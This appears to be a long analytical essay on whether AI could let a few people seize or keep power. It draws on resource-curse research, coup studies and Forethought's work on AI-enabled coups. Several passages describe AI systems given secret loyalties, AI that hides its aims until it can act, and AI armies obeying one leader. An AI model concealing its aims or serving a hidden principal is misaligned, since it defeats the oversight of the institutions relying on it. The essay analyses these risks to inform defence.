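Some states already get most of their money without much help from their people. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual example is a state funded by oil that collects little tax on its people's work. Drago and Laine's title alludes to the "resource curse", the idea that countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to do worse than others.

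Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the political version of this idea with data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997, and concluded that oil and mineral wealth tend to make states less democratic. Middle East specialists had long believed that oil kept the region's governments authoritarian. But nearly all of those governments had been authoritarian since independence, whether or not they had oil, so Ross compared countries around the world to test the claim.

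Ross considered three explanations and found at least limited support for each. One is that a government with oil money can tax people lightly and spend freely on patronage, so fewer people demand a say. Another is that the money pays for more internal security. The third is that growth based on oil doesn't bring the social changes that usually accompany rising incomes and favour democracy. The first two fit the bargaining model well, since oil makes a ruler less dependent on taxpayers and better able to afford repression. But Ross also quotes John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, though heavy taxes had caused revolts there.

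One weakness of comparing countries with each other is that Kuwait and Denmark, for example, differ in many ways besides oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2007), a draft of an article published in 2011, instead follows countries over time. It compares the share of each government's revenue that came from oil or minerals, in some cases back to the early nineteenth century, with a standard score for democracy. These records show what countries were like before they became major producers. The paper also compares producers with similar countries that had little or no oil. When Venezuela found oil in 1917, for example, it was poor and authoritarian, much like neighbouring Colombia. If oil is bad for democracy, Venezuela should have done noticeably worse than Colombia from then on.

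Haber and Menaldo found no general effect of oil or minerals on democracy. They think earlier studies mistook long-standing differences between countries for the effects of oil, partly because their data usually began in the 1970s, when many producers had already been exporting for decades.

This is a serious challenge to Ross, and Haber and Menaldo's method is better suited to a question about change. But to study change within a country, they had to leave Saudi Arabia and Kuwait out of their country-by-country analysis, because both were major producers before independence. They also left out Oman, because its type of government had never changed. If oil mainly keeps existing autocrats in place, these are some of the countries where that effect would be easiest to find. Haber and Menaldo did get similar results from a broader set of countries between 1961 and 2000, which helps, but they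 criticise others for using that same short period.

Later studies haven't settled whether oil hinders democracy. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the literature and found robust evidence for a narrower claim, that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used three measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on any of them. The evidence from individual countries is also mixed. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while major oil producers.

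In Latin America, oil may even have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. As Haber and Menaldo describe his theory, economic elites in very unequal countries resist democracy less when the country has a lot of resource income. Presumably this is because a new government can pay for schools and pensions with oil money, so it has less need to tax the rich. An AI boom might lower the cost of democracy to the rich in the same way.

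We can learn more about leverage by comparing two dictatorships than from these averages. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine quote work by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each has had a single autocrat for decades since, and both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman spent heavily on public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, most people stayed very poor, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as they did in Oman, which is what the bargaining model predicts. If they are right, Omanis were better off because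 they could threaten their ruler. Drago and Laine doubt that anyone could keep up such a threat against a state with advanced surveillance and cheap armed drones, and they point out that a ruler who has bought off a revolt can always go back to repression.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It is a major oil exporter and one of the best-governed countries in the world, with an oil fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. But it had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for countries that are already democratic.

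Norway is a mild test of whether people keep their leverage when the state has oil money. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, so it still depends on people who work and pay tax. By Ross's figures, its fuel exports were about 13% of GDP in 1995, compared with 46% for Kuwait. And no oil state has managed without human soldiers, police and officials. Even the president of Equatorial Guinea, who can neglect most of the population, needs his guards. Oil therefore shows at most what happens when rulers stop needing taxpayers, whereas AI could free them from needing these people too.

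Oil income usually goes straight to the state, whereas private companies would earn most of the income from AI, at least at first. A government that depended on taxing those companies would need to keep them happy. That could restrain a would-be dictator, but it would give leverage to the companies rather than to citizens.

### Would people stop being needed?

The argument assumes that AI can do people's work without them. Economists would ask whether AI substitutes for human labour or complements it. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, works through several standard formulas for how labour and machines combine to produce output, and the answer depends heavily on which formula is right.

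If we ignore ordinary capital, output depends on human labour (L) and AI labour (M). If the two are strict complements, output is the smaller of L/a and M/b, where a and b are the fixed amounts of human and AI labour that each unit of output requires. Adding AI workers then doesn't raise output once human labour is the limiting input, and a general strike would stop all production. If the two are perfect substitutes, output is L + M. With 100 human workers and 900 equally productive AI workers, the humans produce a tenth of the total, and a strike would deprive the owners of only that tenth.

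The widely used Cobb-Douglas formula lies between these. It sets output equal to A × L^α × M^β, where A is general productivity, L is human labour, M is AI labour, and α and β measure how much each kind of labour matters. Stiefenhofer uses it to argue that AI will shift economic power away from people. But by the paper's own wage equation, adding AI workers raises human wages. Human workers' share of labour income is α/(α + β), so if α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, they keep 60% however many AI workers there are. Their share falls only if the technology changes so that α shrinks relative to β. Under this formula, output would also be zero if every human stopped working.

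The formulas show that people's leverage depends on whether there will still be essential tasks that machines can't do, but they can't be used to predict whether any will remain. Kulveit and colleagues note that calculators automated arithmetic, but someone still had to know what to calculate. They think AI can increasingly do both. Carvalho points out that workers who lost manual jobs in the past moved up to jobs that needed more thinking. If machines are better at thinking too, there may be no higher-level jobs for workers to move to. Drago and Laine expect people to keep physical work for longer, until robots can do it.

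A few human tasks may well remain bottlenecks for a long time. The people who do them would have a lot of leverage, but everyone else might not. A small group of irreplaceable technicians could bargain for itself, as well-paid programmers have done, without getting anything for the rest of the population. Even irreplaceable workers would have little leverage if they were easy to coerce.

### Divided elites and public resistance

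The bargaining model treats the elite as one person, but real elites quarrel. A losing faction might offer the public a better deal in return for support. Carvalho accepts that citizens may have to rely on such rivalries, or on a sympathetic faction, but he fears that AI could give a narrow elite a common interest. Elections have partly been a way for elite factions to take turns in power, and an elite that no longer had to share power within its own ranks might stop holding them.

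Rivalry among elites helps ordinary people only if the rivals value their support. Factions value it when they compete for votes, but they have less reason to seek it when they compete using automated factories and armies. Elite division is therefore a good reason to expect functioning democracies to last for some time, but it offers much less hope once elections no longer matter.

There is also evidence that elites don't simply concede the minimum. Ova compares countries using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has everything. In 2019, the United States, Britain and Finland had similar inequality before taxes and benefits, at 0.505, 0.508 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, the figures were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. Ova concludes that governments can choose how much to redistribute, and that elites allow just enough to prevent a revolution.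 The first conclusion follows from the numbers, although Ova admits that differences in pensions and employment explain part of the pattern. The second is much harder to believe, because it would mean that rich Finns are far more afraid of revolution than rich Americans. Differences in parties, unions and public opinion seem a likelier explanation, and those might survive automation better than the fear of a strike.

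Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out people's reactions. These accounts describe many feedback loops that make things worse and none that slow things down, so the society they depict slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to fight over AI well before it reaches its full powers, because they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. The result could be a sudden political break instead of a slow decline.

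This is a fair criticism, and the bargaining model strengthens it, since the best time to resist is while strikes still do damage. But Ova's model gives a reason to doubt that people will resist in time. In it, people join a revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and the opportunity ends after roughly four to nine years, as they get used to their new situation. If their position worsened slowly, or if they grew richer while losing influence, the opportunity might never arise. Whether people resist may therefore depend on whether AI takes their jobs suddenly or a few at a time. However, people also protest about things other than money, which Ova's model mostly ignores.

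### What the labour figures can tell us

So far, the labour evidence in this debate looks fairly reassuring. Writing in early 2025, Carvalho accepted that earlier waves of automation had always created new tasks and never ended in mass unemployment. He also cited considerable evidence that AI was making people more productive in customer support, medical diagnosis and software development, where it was helping workers more than replacing them. But he noted that the share of American income going to workers had fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression, whereas Kulveit and colleagues called it remarkably stable. Both descriptions can be roughly true, because a share can fall by a few points and still look flat over a century. The decline Carvalho described came before companies had widely adopted AI, so AI can't have caused much of it.

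These figures are evidence against the claim that mass displacement had already happened by early 2025. They are much weaker evidence about the argument here, which concerns systems that can do nearly all of people's work. People who expect such systems within ten years would have predicted roughly the same labour market for early 2025 as people who never expect them.

Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, a group made up mostly of rich democracies. If taxes on AI companies pushed that share towards the proportions that Norway or Saudi Arabia get from oil, governments would be growing less dependent on their citizens. If AI profits grew much faster than wages, most people could keep their jobs and still lose the leverage that strikes and tax revolts once gave them.

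## How could a few people use AI to seize or keep control?

In the bargaining model, people lost most of their leverage once repression became easy, even if a strike could still hurt the elite. Repression has usually been hard because rulers had to find many people willing to carry it out. So the premise that AI can replace people applies to workers and also to the soldiers, police and officials who can stop a ruler simply by disobeying him.

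### Why a coup depends on what soldiers expect

Singh (2014), in *Seizing Power*, argued that the two sides in a coup hold back from fighting because they belong to the same country and want to rule it, not ruin it in a civil war. The side that seems to be losing usually surrenders or runs away, so the outcome doesn't usually depend on which side is stronger or more skilful, as it might in a battle. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

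A coup isn't much like an election among officers either. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Orbach's review of the book, most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said they chose sides with little regard to their own politics. They backed the side they expected to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

Game theorists call this a coordination game, meaning that each player's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. Suppose an officer loses nothing if he ends up on the winning side, loses 5 if he stays loyal and the coup succeeds, and loses 10 if he joins and it fails. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, he does better by joining when 5p is greater than 10(1 − p), or when p is above two-thirds. The coup succeeds if enough officers join, and they are all making the same calculation, so his estimate of p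 depends largely on what he thinks the others' estimates are.

This is why plotters head for the broadcasting station. Their best move is to announce that they have already won, because officers who believe it will join them and so make it true. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook's review. Generals are better at it than captains because they have more influence over what other officers hear and believe, and coups led by generals succeed more often.

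The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 fits this account well. Hardliners detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the streets. They had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who was holding out in the parliament building. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. According to Singh, the plotters became almost certain their soldiers would disobey, and called off the attack on parliament.

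Some of their soldiers really had disobeyed. The Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men* reported an interview in which Yeltsin said that about twenty commanders of Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit, had refused to storm the building despite threats of execution. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, had sat in on planning sessions for the coup but refused to arrest Yeltsin. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) attributes his refusal mainly to his wish to end up on the winning side.

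Orbach accepts most of this but thinks Singh gives ideology too little weight. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data leave out the coups of the 1930s and 1940s. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would never follow the plotters while he was alive. Junior officers seized central Tokyo in February 1936, and some generals wavered until the emperor ordered them to crush the revolt, after which nobody with influence could support it.

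Suppose an officer in the example also loses c by taking part in something he thinks is wrong. He then joins only if p is above (10 + c)/15. If c is 2, he has to think the coup is more than 80% likely to succeed. If c is 5 or more, no bluff will persuade him. So Singh is probably right about officers with mild preferences, and Orbach is right that some officers have convictions strong enough to stop a coup.

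Machines that obeyed one person would change this calculation, because the plotter would not need to bluff or persuade them. He might need only a few. If everyone knew that some automated units were certain to follow him, human officers would think the coup more likely to succeed, and more of them would join. A partly automated army could therefore be more vulnerable to a coup than its share of machines suggests.

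### When soldiers refuse

On 3 December 2024 South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol, who was in a long dispute with the opposition majority in the National Assembly, declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the parliament building. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* calls this an attempted self-coup, in which a sitting leader illegally disables other state institutions to consolidate power.

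The Assembly had the right to demand an end to martial law, so Yoon had to stop it from voting. The Constitutional Court found that he had told the Army Special Warfare Command to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough members had arrived for a vote. Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), an unofficial translation of the ruling, describes soldiers arriving by helicopter and breaking windows to get in. The police sealed off the building, and some members climbed over the walls.

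But the soldiers never removed the lawmakers. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, said three days later that he had defied the order because it was clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). In the Korea Times's slightly different account (2024), he stopped the troops from entering after commanders at the scene told him, "We cannot proceed". The two accounts could both be true, but Kwak had sent the troops there, so he had good reason to emphasise his refusal.

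The Court's own finding, which is more reliable, was that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. Such passivity may be more typical than mutiny. People who don't openly refuse an order can still frustrate it by going slowly, asking for clarification or waiting for someone else to move first.

It can be very hard to tell afterwards whether someone refused an order. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* praised Colonel Cho Sung-hyun as one of the hidden heroes of the night for telling his troops not to cross a bridge on the way to parliament. One special prosecutor didn't charge him, judging that his response had been passive or amounted to refusal. In August 2026 another team of prosecutors disagreed and indicted him for his part in the insurrection, as Asia Business Daily's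 *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports. He says he was deliberately passive.

The judge who convicted Yoon of rebellion found that he had wanted to establish unchecked power for a "considerable" time, CBS News reported. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 and has appealed. If his troops had been machines that carried out orders promptly, the lawmakers' chances would have depended on whether the designers had built them to refuse an order like his.

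*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) gives some idea of how much refusal matters in general. It compared 323 major campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

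They think this is because nonviolent campaigns attract more people and violence against them tends to backfire. Soldiers are more reluctant to shoot at an unarmed crowd than at people shooting at them, and may change sides more readily if they don't expect the other side to kill them. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, large-scale defections from the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success, while international sanctions made no difference.

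But contrary to what Stephan and Chenoweth expected, nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on whether the security forces defected. Defections occurred in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones, so almost half of the nonviolent successes happened without them. They suggest that officials and other civilians may change sides even when soldiers don't, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

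They also admit that their data may overstate how often nonviolence succeeds, because a peaceful movement that the police crush in its first week is rarely recorded. They tried to correct for this by asking experts to name failed campaigns missing from the data. People may also be more likely to choose peaceful methods where those methods have a better chance. So the gap between 53% and 26% probably overstates the effect of nonviolence itself. The link between defection and success matters more here. With an automated army, a protest movement could no longer hope for soldiers to defect, which is one of the best things that can happen to it, but a ruler who still needed human officials could lose power anyway.

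### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is the most thorough account of how AI could remove this check. They consider AI systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They stressed that AI was then far from this capable, but thought such systems might plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

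They note that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In the example above, p starts close to zero, so almost nobody attempts a coup. AI workers that put one leader's orders above everything else would make the soldiers' expectations irrelevant. A head of state or a senior officer could use such workers in an army, and a chief executive could use them inside an AI company. After a coup, the new ruler could even replace the human allies who helped.

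For this to happen, AI has to be able to do the work of the people who now carry out orders, the army or government has to use it, and its designers have to rank the leader's wishes above the law. Forethought doesn't expect the designers to do this by default, because many people would be watching and would want military systems to obey the law. But a president is often the legal head of the armed forces, so he would have a respectable reason to insist that military robots obey him. In a war or an emergency, fewer people would have time to object.

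It is also hard to decide what a robot soldier should do. Forethought notes that designers of military AI systems have built them only to follow instructions, leaving human operators responsible for keeping within the law. To prevent coups, an autonomous army would sometimes have to refuse an order even when a commander insisted it was legal. Many people would reasonably be uneasy about this, because a machine that wrongly refused an order in wartime could get people killed. It may also be unclear which orders are legal, since courts and presidents sometimes disagree about what the law is.

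The best safeguard is probably to divide control, so that no one person can command enough machines to take over a country. Several senior officers might have to approve an order, perhaps with a judge able to veto it. The machines wouldn't need to understand constitutional law. But divided control would still be a weaker protection than a human army. If three of five generals had to approve an order, a plotter among them would need to persuade only two others, rather than the thousands of people he would need with a human army.

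### Secret loyalties

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve the institution using it but works for someone else, as a spy does. A government could buy an AI army believing that it would obey the law, then discover during a crisis that it obeyed somebody in the company that supplied it.

Forethought thinks leaders of AI companies are the most likely to exploit this, because they have the most influence over how their systems are made. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign power might also try. It would have been very difficult in 2025. Researchers had already shown that an AI system could hide its aims until it had a chance to act on them, but the deception was crude and easy to discover, and creating it took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

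Secretly building a loyalty into AI systems would become easier if AI took over most of the work of developing AI, because fewer human colleagues would be there to notice anything odd. Inspectors would also have to be less capable than the company that made the systems, or have too little access to them. The loyalty would matter only if an army or government relied heavily on the affected systems.

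Armies could protect themselves by buying AI systems from several independent companies, since it is much less likely that all of them would be compromised on behalf of the same person. Independent audits would also help, as would stronger security inside AI companies, especially if it applied to senior executives. But audits might not keep up. Forethought says secret loyalties and the methods of detecting them will both become more sophisticated, and it doesn't claim to know which will improve faster.

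### Exclusive access to powerful AI

An army without robots could still be in danger if a few people had access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. Company executives and senior officials are again the most likely to have such access. Public access to the most dangerous capabilities would probably be restricted for safety reasons, but a chief executive could claim to need unrestricted use to do his job, and a head of state could cite national security.

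Forethought tries to estimate how much labour AI might let one person control. If AI systems needed no more computation than a human brain does, a leading company in 2030 might be able to run between one and ten billion of them at once. That assumption is very uncertain, and many copies of one system would be worth less than the same number of different people. But even a thousandth of that number would give someone an enormous staff that would not talk to journalists.

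Such a staff could look for weaknesses in the computers that control other people's weapons. It could also design new weapons and, if it had factories and robots that worked without people, produce them in secret. Today, building an army takes so many people and so much time that the government would notice long before the army was dangerous. Forethought also suggests that the plotters might need to control only a fraction of a country's forces, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when they could keep the rest from intervening.

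All of this requires the leading AI to be far ahead of everyone else's, and to stay far ahead for long enough to use the advantage. A small group with slightly better AI would be good at research, but would have little chance of defeating an army.

Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several groups that don't answer to each other, such as employees, auditors and members of the legislature, and with the public when that is safe. Governments and companies should also use new hacking abilities to secure important systems before others can attack them, and weapons research should have proper government oversight. A determined leader might dismantle some of these protections. Forethought expects, though, that many potential coup leaders would be opportunists who would take power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years preparing. That seems plausible, and it would make even imperfect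 protections worthwhile.

The three dangers could also reinforce each other. A chief executive whose AI workers obeyed only him would find it easier to give later systems a secret loyalty. And if most officers in an army relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could tell all of them at once that a coup had already succeeded. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station but couldn't convince people that they had won, because President Erdoğan appeared on air through a phone and crowds surrounded their tanks. Orbach thinks modern countries have too many channels of information for plotters to convince everyone by seizing a broadcaster, but widespread reliance on one AI adviser could make that kind of deception work again.

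### Dismantling the checks gradually

An elected leader could keep power without a coup in the ordinary sense by weakening the courts, the press and the electoral authorities one at a time, mostly by legal means, until nobody could remove him. Political scientists call this backsliding. It doesn't require AI, and it has become a growing concern as military coups have become less common.

Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, which AI could provide. With cheap AI workers, a leader could check every opponent's taxes and permits, prosecute whatever turned up, and leave his supporters alone. Each case might be legally sound, and the abuse would lie in choosing whom to investigate.

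A leader could also use AI to replace civil servants who delay orders, leak documents or resign in protest. Forethought is particularly worried about this happening in bodies that exist to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions. Exclusive access to an AI that is very good at strategy might also help the leader find loopholes in the constitution, divide the opposition and win elections by large margins.

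In the near future, the gradual route seems more plausible than a robot army. It needs AI that can do office work rather than win battles, and governments already have reasons to buy such systems, since they could improve services and save money. It is also harder to resist, because a clerk who watches software take over part of his job never faces a choice as obviously serious as dragging lawmakers out of parliament was for the soldiers in Seoul.

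But a gradual takeover gives people time to react. Voters can remove the leader or his party while elections are still fair, and judges can strike down his measures while officials still obey the courts. The takeover's success therefore depends largely on whether AI can help a government control what people do and think.

### Surveillance in China

The best evidence on control comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of Chinese facial recognition by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, which Carvalho cites. *AI-tocracy* used a global database of events to identify 9,267 instances of political unrest between 2014 and 2020, and examined nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

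Unrest led local governments to buy the technology, which then reduced unrest. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more new products for both the government and ordinary customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other. This goes against the idea that dictatorships will always fall behind in advanced technology because they stifle innovation.

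But the study describes earlier AI, which could recognise a face in a crowd but couldn't read everyone's messages and write a report on each person. Contracts also don't show how officials used what they bought, and an events database can include only reported unrest, so it might miss protests that the authorities kept out of the news.

Facial recognition also didn't remove the need for police, because somebody still has to arrest the protesters a camera identifies. But the technology lets the same number of officers watch and frighten many more people, so a ruler needs fewer willing helpers. In the bargaining model, this lowers the cost of repression without bringing it close to zero. China already had a strong authoritarian government, so the study is good evidence that AI can help such a government stay in power, but weak evidence that the same cameras would let a democratic leader become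 a dictator.

### Persuasion

A leader would need less force if he could talk people into supporting him. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give strong reason to think that AI can persuade people better than a skilled human can, at least in writing. In their experiments, AI changed people's attitudes more than ordinary people or elite competitive debaters did.

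They then recruited nineteen professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically had about ten thousand conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). The AI was also better at getting people to give real money to charity, which matters because people often express opinions they wouldn't pay to support.

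The AI may have succeeded partly by giving people concrete facts about what their donation would achieve. The people it spoke to also rated it above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers had listed in advance, including stirring emotions and getting people to plan how they would act. It doesn't seem to have relied on a single trick that people could learn to spot.

The experiment is too limited to show that whoever has the best AI can now win any election. The conversations were in text, but canvassers may persuade people partly through their voice, their face and having come to the door. Nineteen canvassers from one firm are also a small sample of the profession. More importantly, a person in an experiment talks to one persuader, while a voter hears from rival parties, friends, newspapers and colleagues, and can ignore all of them. Giving to a charity is also a much smaller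 step than agreeing to let a president cancel an election.

An advantage over human canvassers is also weak evidence about a contest between two AIs. If every party had equally persuasive systems, their efforts might largely cancel out. Forethought fears a leader whose opponents have nothing comparable. The experiment makes that fear more reasonable because it suggests that such a leader would have a real advantage, but we can't infer from it how many votes that advantage would win.

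### Why it might not work

A ruler might be afraid to use an AI army. Human guards sometimes betray their ruler, but rarely all at once, whereas thousands of copies of one AI system would share any hidden flaw or secret loyalty. A president who replaced his soldiers with robots would be trusting his life to the company that made them. So although secret loyalties make some coups easier, the possibility of them also gives a sensible head of state a reason not to attempt a coup that relies on AI soldiers.

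This would deter some people, but it is hard to rely on. Forethought agrees that nobody is likely to attempt a coup with an AI that obviously has aims of its own, but an AI that hid its aims well would not deter anyone. The coup might then succeed, and the AI might turn on the person who used it only later, which would not help anyone else. Ambitious people also take foolish risks, as Yoon did when he relied on troops who would not fully carry out his orders.

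Another objection is that armies are slow to adopt new technology. They test equipment for years and have especially good reason to worry about weapons that might disobey. Robots also have to become much cheaper and more capable before they can replace infantry. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025 and might eventually cost less than $1, but it would still need to be able to do a soldier's job.

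This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will stage a coup with a robot army soon. But Forethought replies that armies will hurry if they think a rival is about to overtake them, and rapid progress in AI-designed weapons could make every army think so. Even if armies move slowly, a leader could still automate the civil service, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone and the pressure to save money is constant.

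The most hopeful objection is that a ruler's opponents would have AI too. Courts could use it to examine thousands of government decisions for signs of bias, journalists to trace money, and legislatures to check ministers' claims. Forethought accepts that it would still be hard for a small group to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities. With equal access, defenders could also find and repair security weaknesses before hackers exploited them.

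But even a court with excellent legal advice from AI needs somebody to enforce its rulings. In January 2025 Yoon used his Presidential Security Service to obstruct investigators who had come to arrest him, for which he later received a seven-year sentence, according to UA.News' *Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. The investigators eventually arrested him, but this would have been much harder if his guards had been machines that took orders only from him, however good the investigators' own AI was.

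## Who controls the strongest AI now, and could a lead become permanent?

A ruler's opponents could use AI to resist him only if theirs was about as good as his. That depends on the argument's third premise, that few people will control the AI. A handful of companies now make the strongest models, but no model has stayed ahead for long. The worry is that if AI takes over most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it.

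### How concentrated the industry is

Very few companies supply the chips that AI needs. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the machines TSMC uses to print the finest circuits. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own a large share of the data centres that house the chips, and rent computing power to other AI companies.

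Different companies dominate different stages of AI production, so none can build a frontier model without relying on several others. Google comes closest to doing it alone, because it designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, but it still needs TSMC to make the chips. These companies have plenty of leverage over one another, but that does little for anyone outside the industry.

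Investors also have leverage over frontier AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that these companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Most of what they spend comes from outside investors rather than customers, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). A chief executive who keeps needing new funding has to answer to those investors. He would lose that constraint if AI earned enough to pay for its own chips.

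Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70% of the capacity available a year from now will come from chips that haven't been installed yet. So a company's existing chips matter less than its place in the queue for new ones, and whoever controls that queue has a lot of influence over which companies can keep competing.

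Businesses also buy most of their AI from a few suppliers. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through APIs in 2025. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model the supplier runs. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Even if the three companies had split the 88% equally, the total would be at least 2,581, well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines.

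Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral source, and its figure leaves out consumers and the AI that these companies use themselves. Market shares have also changed a lot, with OpenAI's falling from about half in 2023 to just over a quarter in 2025, by Menlo's estimates. Having only three big suppliers raises competition concerns, but it is still far from power concentration in the sense used here, because customers can switch and governments can regulate all three.

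### How long leaders stay ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026. The median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

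These figures count models, so they give too high a count of how often one company overtakes another. After OpenAI's o1-mini set a record in September 2024, the next four record-holders in Epoch AI's list were OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. In two of those four changes, OpenAI replaced its own model.

Still, the leading companies are very close. The best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released between February and April 2026 all scored between 155 and 160. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the whole group was within about four months of the leader. The margin of error on each score is wider than the gaps between them, so some of the changes of lead may be noise.

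There is less competition between countries. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how far everyone else is behind the leading companies. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, by Epoch AI's measure. The lag may be closer to seven months, which is still short, because the frontier rises by 14 points a year and so takes about that long to gain 8.

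Catching up seems to take much less computing power than leading. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores less than two points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI's data suggest that Moonshot used about a tenth as much computing power to train its model, although Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. A model can also come close to another's test scores without being as useful in practice.

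Even so, followers have an advantage, because they know what is possible and can often find out how the leader did it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training the final models. A follower can skip many experiments whose results are already known.

This evidence covers only models that outsiders can test. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the systems that matter most for AI research internally first, and could automate much of that research without outsiders noticing. If a company kept its best model private for six months, the index would not show any lead that model gave it during that time. The public figures are therefore good evidence that no company had a large, lasting lead in released models, but weaker evidence about private ones.

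### Why a short lag could start to matter

How much more capable a four-month lead makes the leader depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every d months, a leader who is four months ahead has 2^(4/d) times the capability of the follower. The leader is therefore twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Capability has no natural unit, so "16 times as capable" needs interpretation. It could mean that the leading company can run 16 times as many equally good AI workers as a follower on the same number of chips. The follower could make up for a twofold gap by buying twice as many chips, but it would have much more trouble finding 16 times as many.

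AI could speed up the doubling by doing the research itself, and this has partly begun. AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The company also reports that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues, who cite these figures, include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, so they may know more about this than most people, but the figures are still Anthropic's measurements of itself.

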